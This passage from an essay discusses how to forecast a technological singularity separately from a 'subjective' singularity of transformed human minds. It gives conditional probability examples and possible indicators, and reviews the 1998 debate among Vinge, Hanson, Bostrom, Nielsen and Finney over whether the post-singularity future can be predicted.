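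A criterion for the subjective singularity is harder to write. In Edge's *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil points out that there is no scientific way to measure someone else's subjective experience, because other people have access only to behaviour and reports, so a forecaster has to rely on outward signs. One possible criterion is that at least a tenth of adults have had their brains altered or their minds uploaded, that the change has lasted at least a year, and that most of them report kinds of experience that unaltered people cannot recognise from their own lives. If the change adds a new sense, testers could check whether people who have it can distinguish things that nobody else can. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but stating it makes the forecast testable.

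With separate criteria for the two events, a forecaster can estimate the probability of a subjective singularity both with and without a technological one. Suppose she gives superior machines a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. She gives a subjective singularity by 2060 a 40 per cent chance if the machines arrive by then and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. The chance of both events is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent. The chance of only the machines is 36 per cent, of only the subjective singularity 4 per cent, and of neither 36 per cent. If she had announced only "a 60 per cent chance of the singularity by 2050", her readers would not have learned that she thinks human experience will probably stay much as it is through 2060 even if the machines arrive.

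Someone who believes the two singularities must coincide has to put the chance of transformed minds close to 100 per cent if superior machines arrive and close to zero if they don't. Few people would defend both figures after seeing them written down. Even a forecast of 40 per cent with the machines and 10 per cent without them wouldn't show that the machines cause the change, because a breakthrough in brain science might make both events more likely.

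Forecasters should also estimate the lag between the two events directly, because it can be long even when the forecast dates match. For example, a forecaster might consider two futures equally likely. In one, superior machines come in 2035 and transformed minds in 2055; in the other, the order is reversed. Her average date for each event is 2045, but the events are twenty years apart in both futures.

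The two events also need different indicators. For superior machines, Vinge suggested watching how well engineers cope with large software projects and whether they succeed in applying ideas from biology to huge networks of processors. He also expected technology to cause lasting unemployment. A more precise indicator is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the spring survey, the median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's three groups were three to four hours for the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes in early May, while the survey was still open. That is useful evidence about machines, but very little evidence about when anyone will have a different kind of mind.

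For uploading, the first milestone to watch is the emulation of a worm. The median neuroscientist surveyed gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2035 and an even chance by 2045, about 21 years after the survey. If a laboratory faithfully emulated a worm in 2031, it would have taken seven years instead of 21. That would be a first hint that the speed-up, k, is around 3, at least for worms. The speed-up might not carry over to people, whose brains are far harder to record. A mouse emulation that remembered the original mouse's way through a maze would be much stronger evidence.

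For changes to living brains, the most useful number is how many healthy people have chosen a lasting alteration. Patients who recover lost sight or movement show that the technology is improving, but not that people want new kinds of experience. Regulators' decisions would also help. If several countries approved a permanent mood-altering implant for people with no illness, forecasters should shorten their estimate of the lag between the two events, even if AI had made no progress that year.

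### Whether anyone can predict past the singularity

Conditional forecasts are worthless if nobody can know anything about the world after superior machines arrive. Vinge's essay encouraged the idea that such knowledge is impossible, describing an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to feel. Several contributors to Hanson's 1998 colloquium attacked that view.

Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. It is reasonable to say that people don't know much about the world after a singularity, but the claim that they can't know is stronger. Anyone who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not foresee the effects of their actions. Bostrom made some predictions himself, including that a superintelligence would spread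 through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that if its makers gave it the values they intended, people could predict much of what it would do by finding out what those makers wanted. He granted that the makers might make a serious mistake, which is a large exception, and that it could be very difficult to work out what would best serve a given value.

Michael Nielsen objected that prediction requires only grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others, not certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Physics also lets people rule some things out, such as signals that travel faster than light, no matter how intelligent the sender is. A conditional forecast needs to meet only this standard, though that is easier when predicting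 the limits of machines than when predicting what people will choose to do to their own minds. Nielsen doubted that anyone could say much about how social and political institutions would develop.

Hanson objected to Vinge's suggestion that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have a general language and can understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail. Groups can also understand and manage things too complex for any one member. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead, which gets thicker with distance, rather than a wall. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the later future at all.

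Being able to understand something in principle may not help if the explanation takes too long. Nobody has yet followed the whole of this year's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although it consists entirely of small logical steps. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem. Similarly, forecasters can estimate whether a tenth of humanity will have brain implants without following a superior machine's reasoning about them.

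Vinge wrote that he had come to find views like Hanson's more plausible over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. During the discussion, he reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson replied that this mostly satisfied him, and turned to Vinge's claims about timing. Hal Finney, in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), thought people might be like ants beside such minds and still predict some of those minds' behaviour, as ants do with people.

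Finney allowed that the mental life of these minds might be far beyond anything people can imagine. Bostrom had also distinguished between knowing what such minds experience and predicting what they do. If a superintelligence set out to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, people might predict that it would do so and still have no idea what it would feel like. He thought posthumans could be as mysterious to people in this one respect as people are to goldfish, but that people could still make useful predictions about their behavior.

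A forecast can describe a technological singularity more fully than a subjective one. A superior machine's abilities are a matter of behaviour, so a forecast of its arrival can describe the whole event. A forecast of transformed human experience can cover when it will begin, how many people will take part and whether they will want to go back, but not what the experience will be like. Children who predict that they will fall in love one day are in much the same position. Most of them are right, and a few could guess the decade, but the prediction tells them almost nothing about what being in love will be like.
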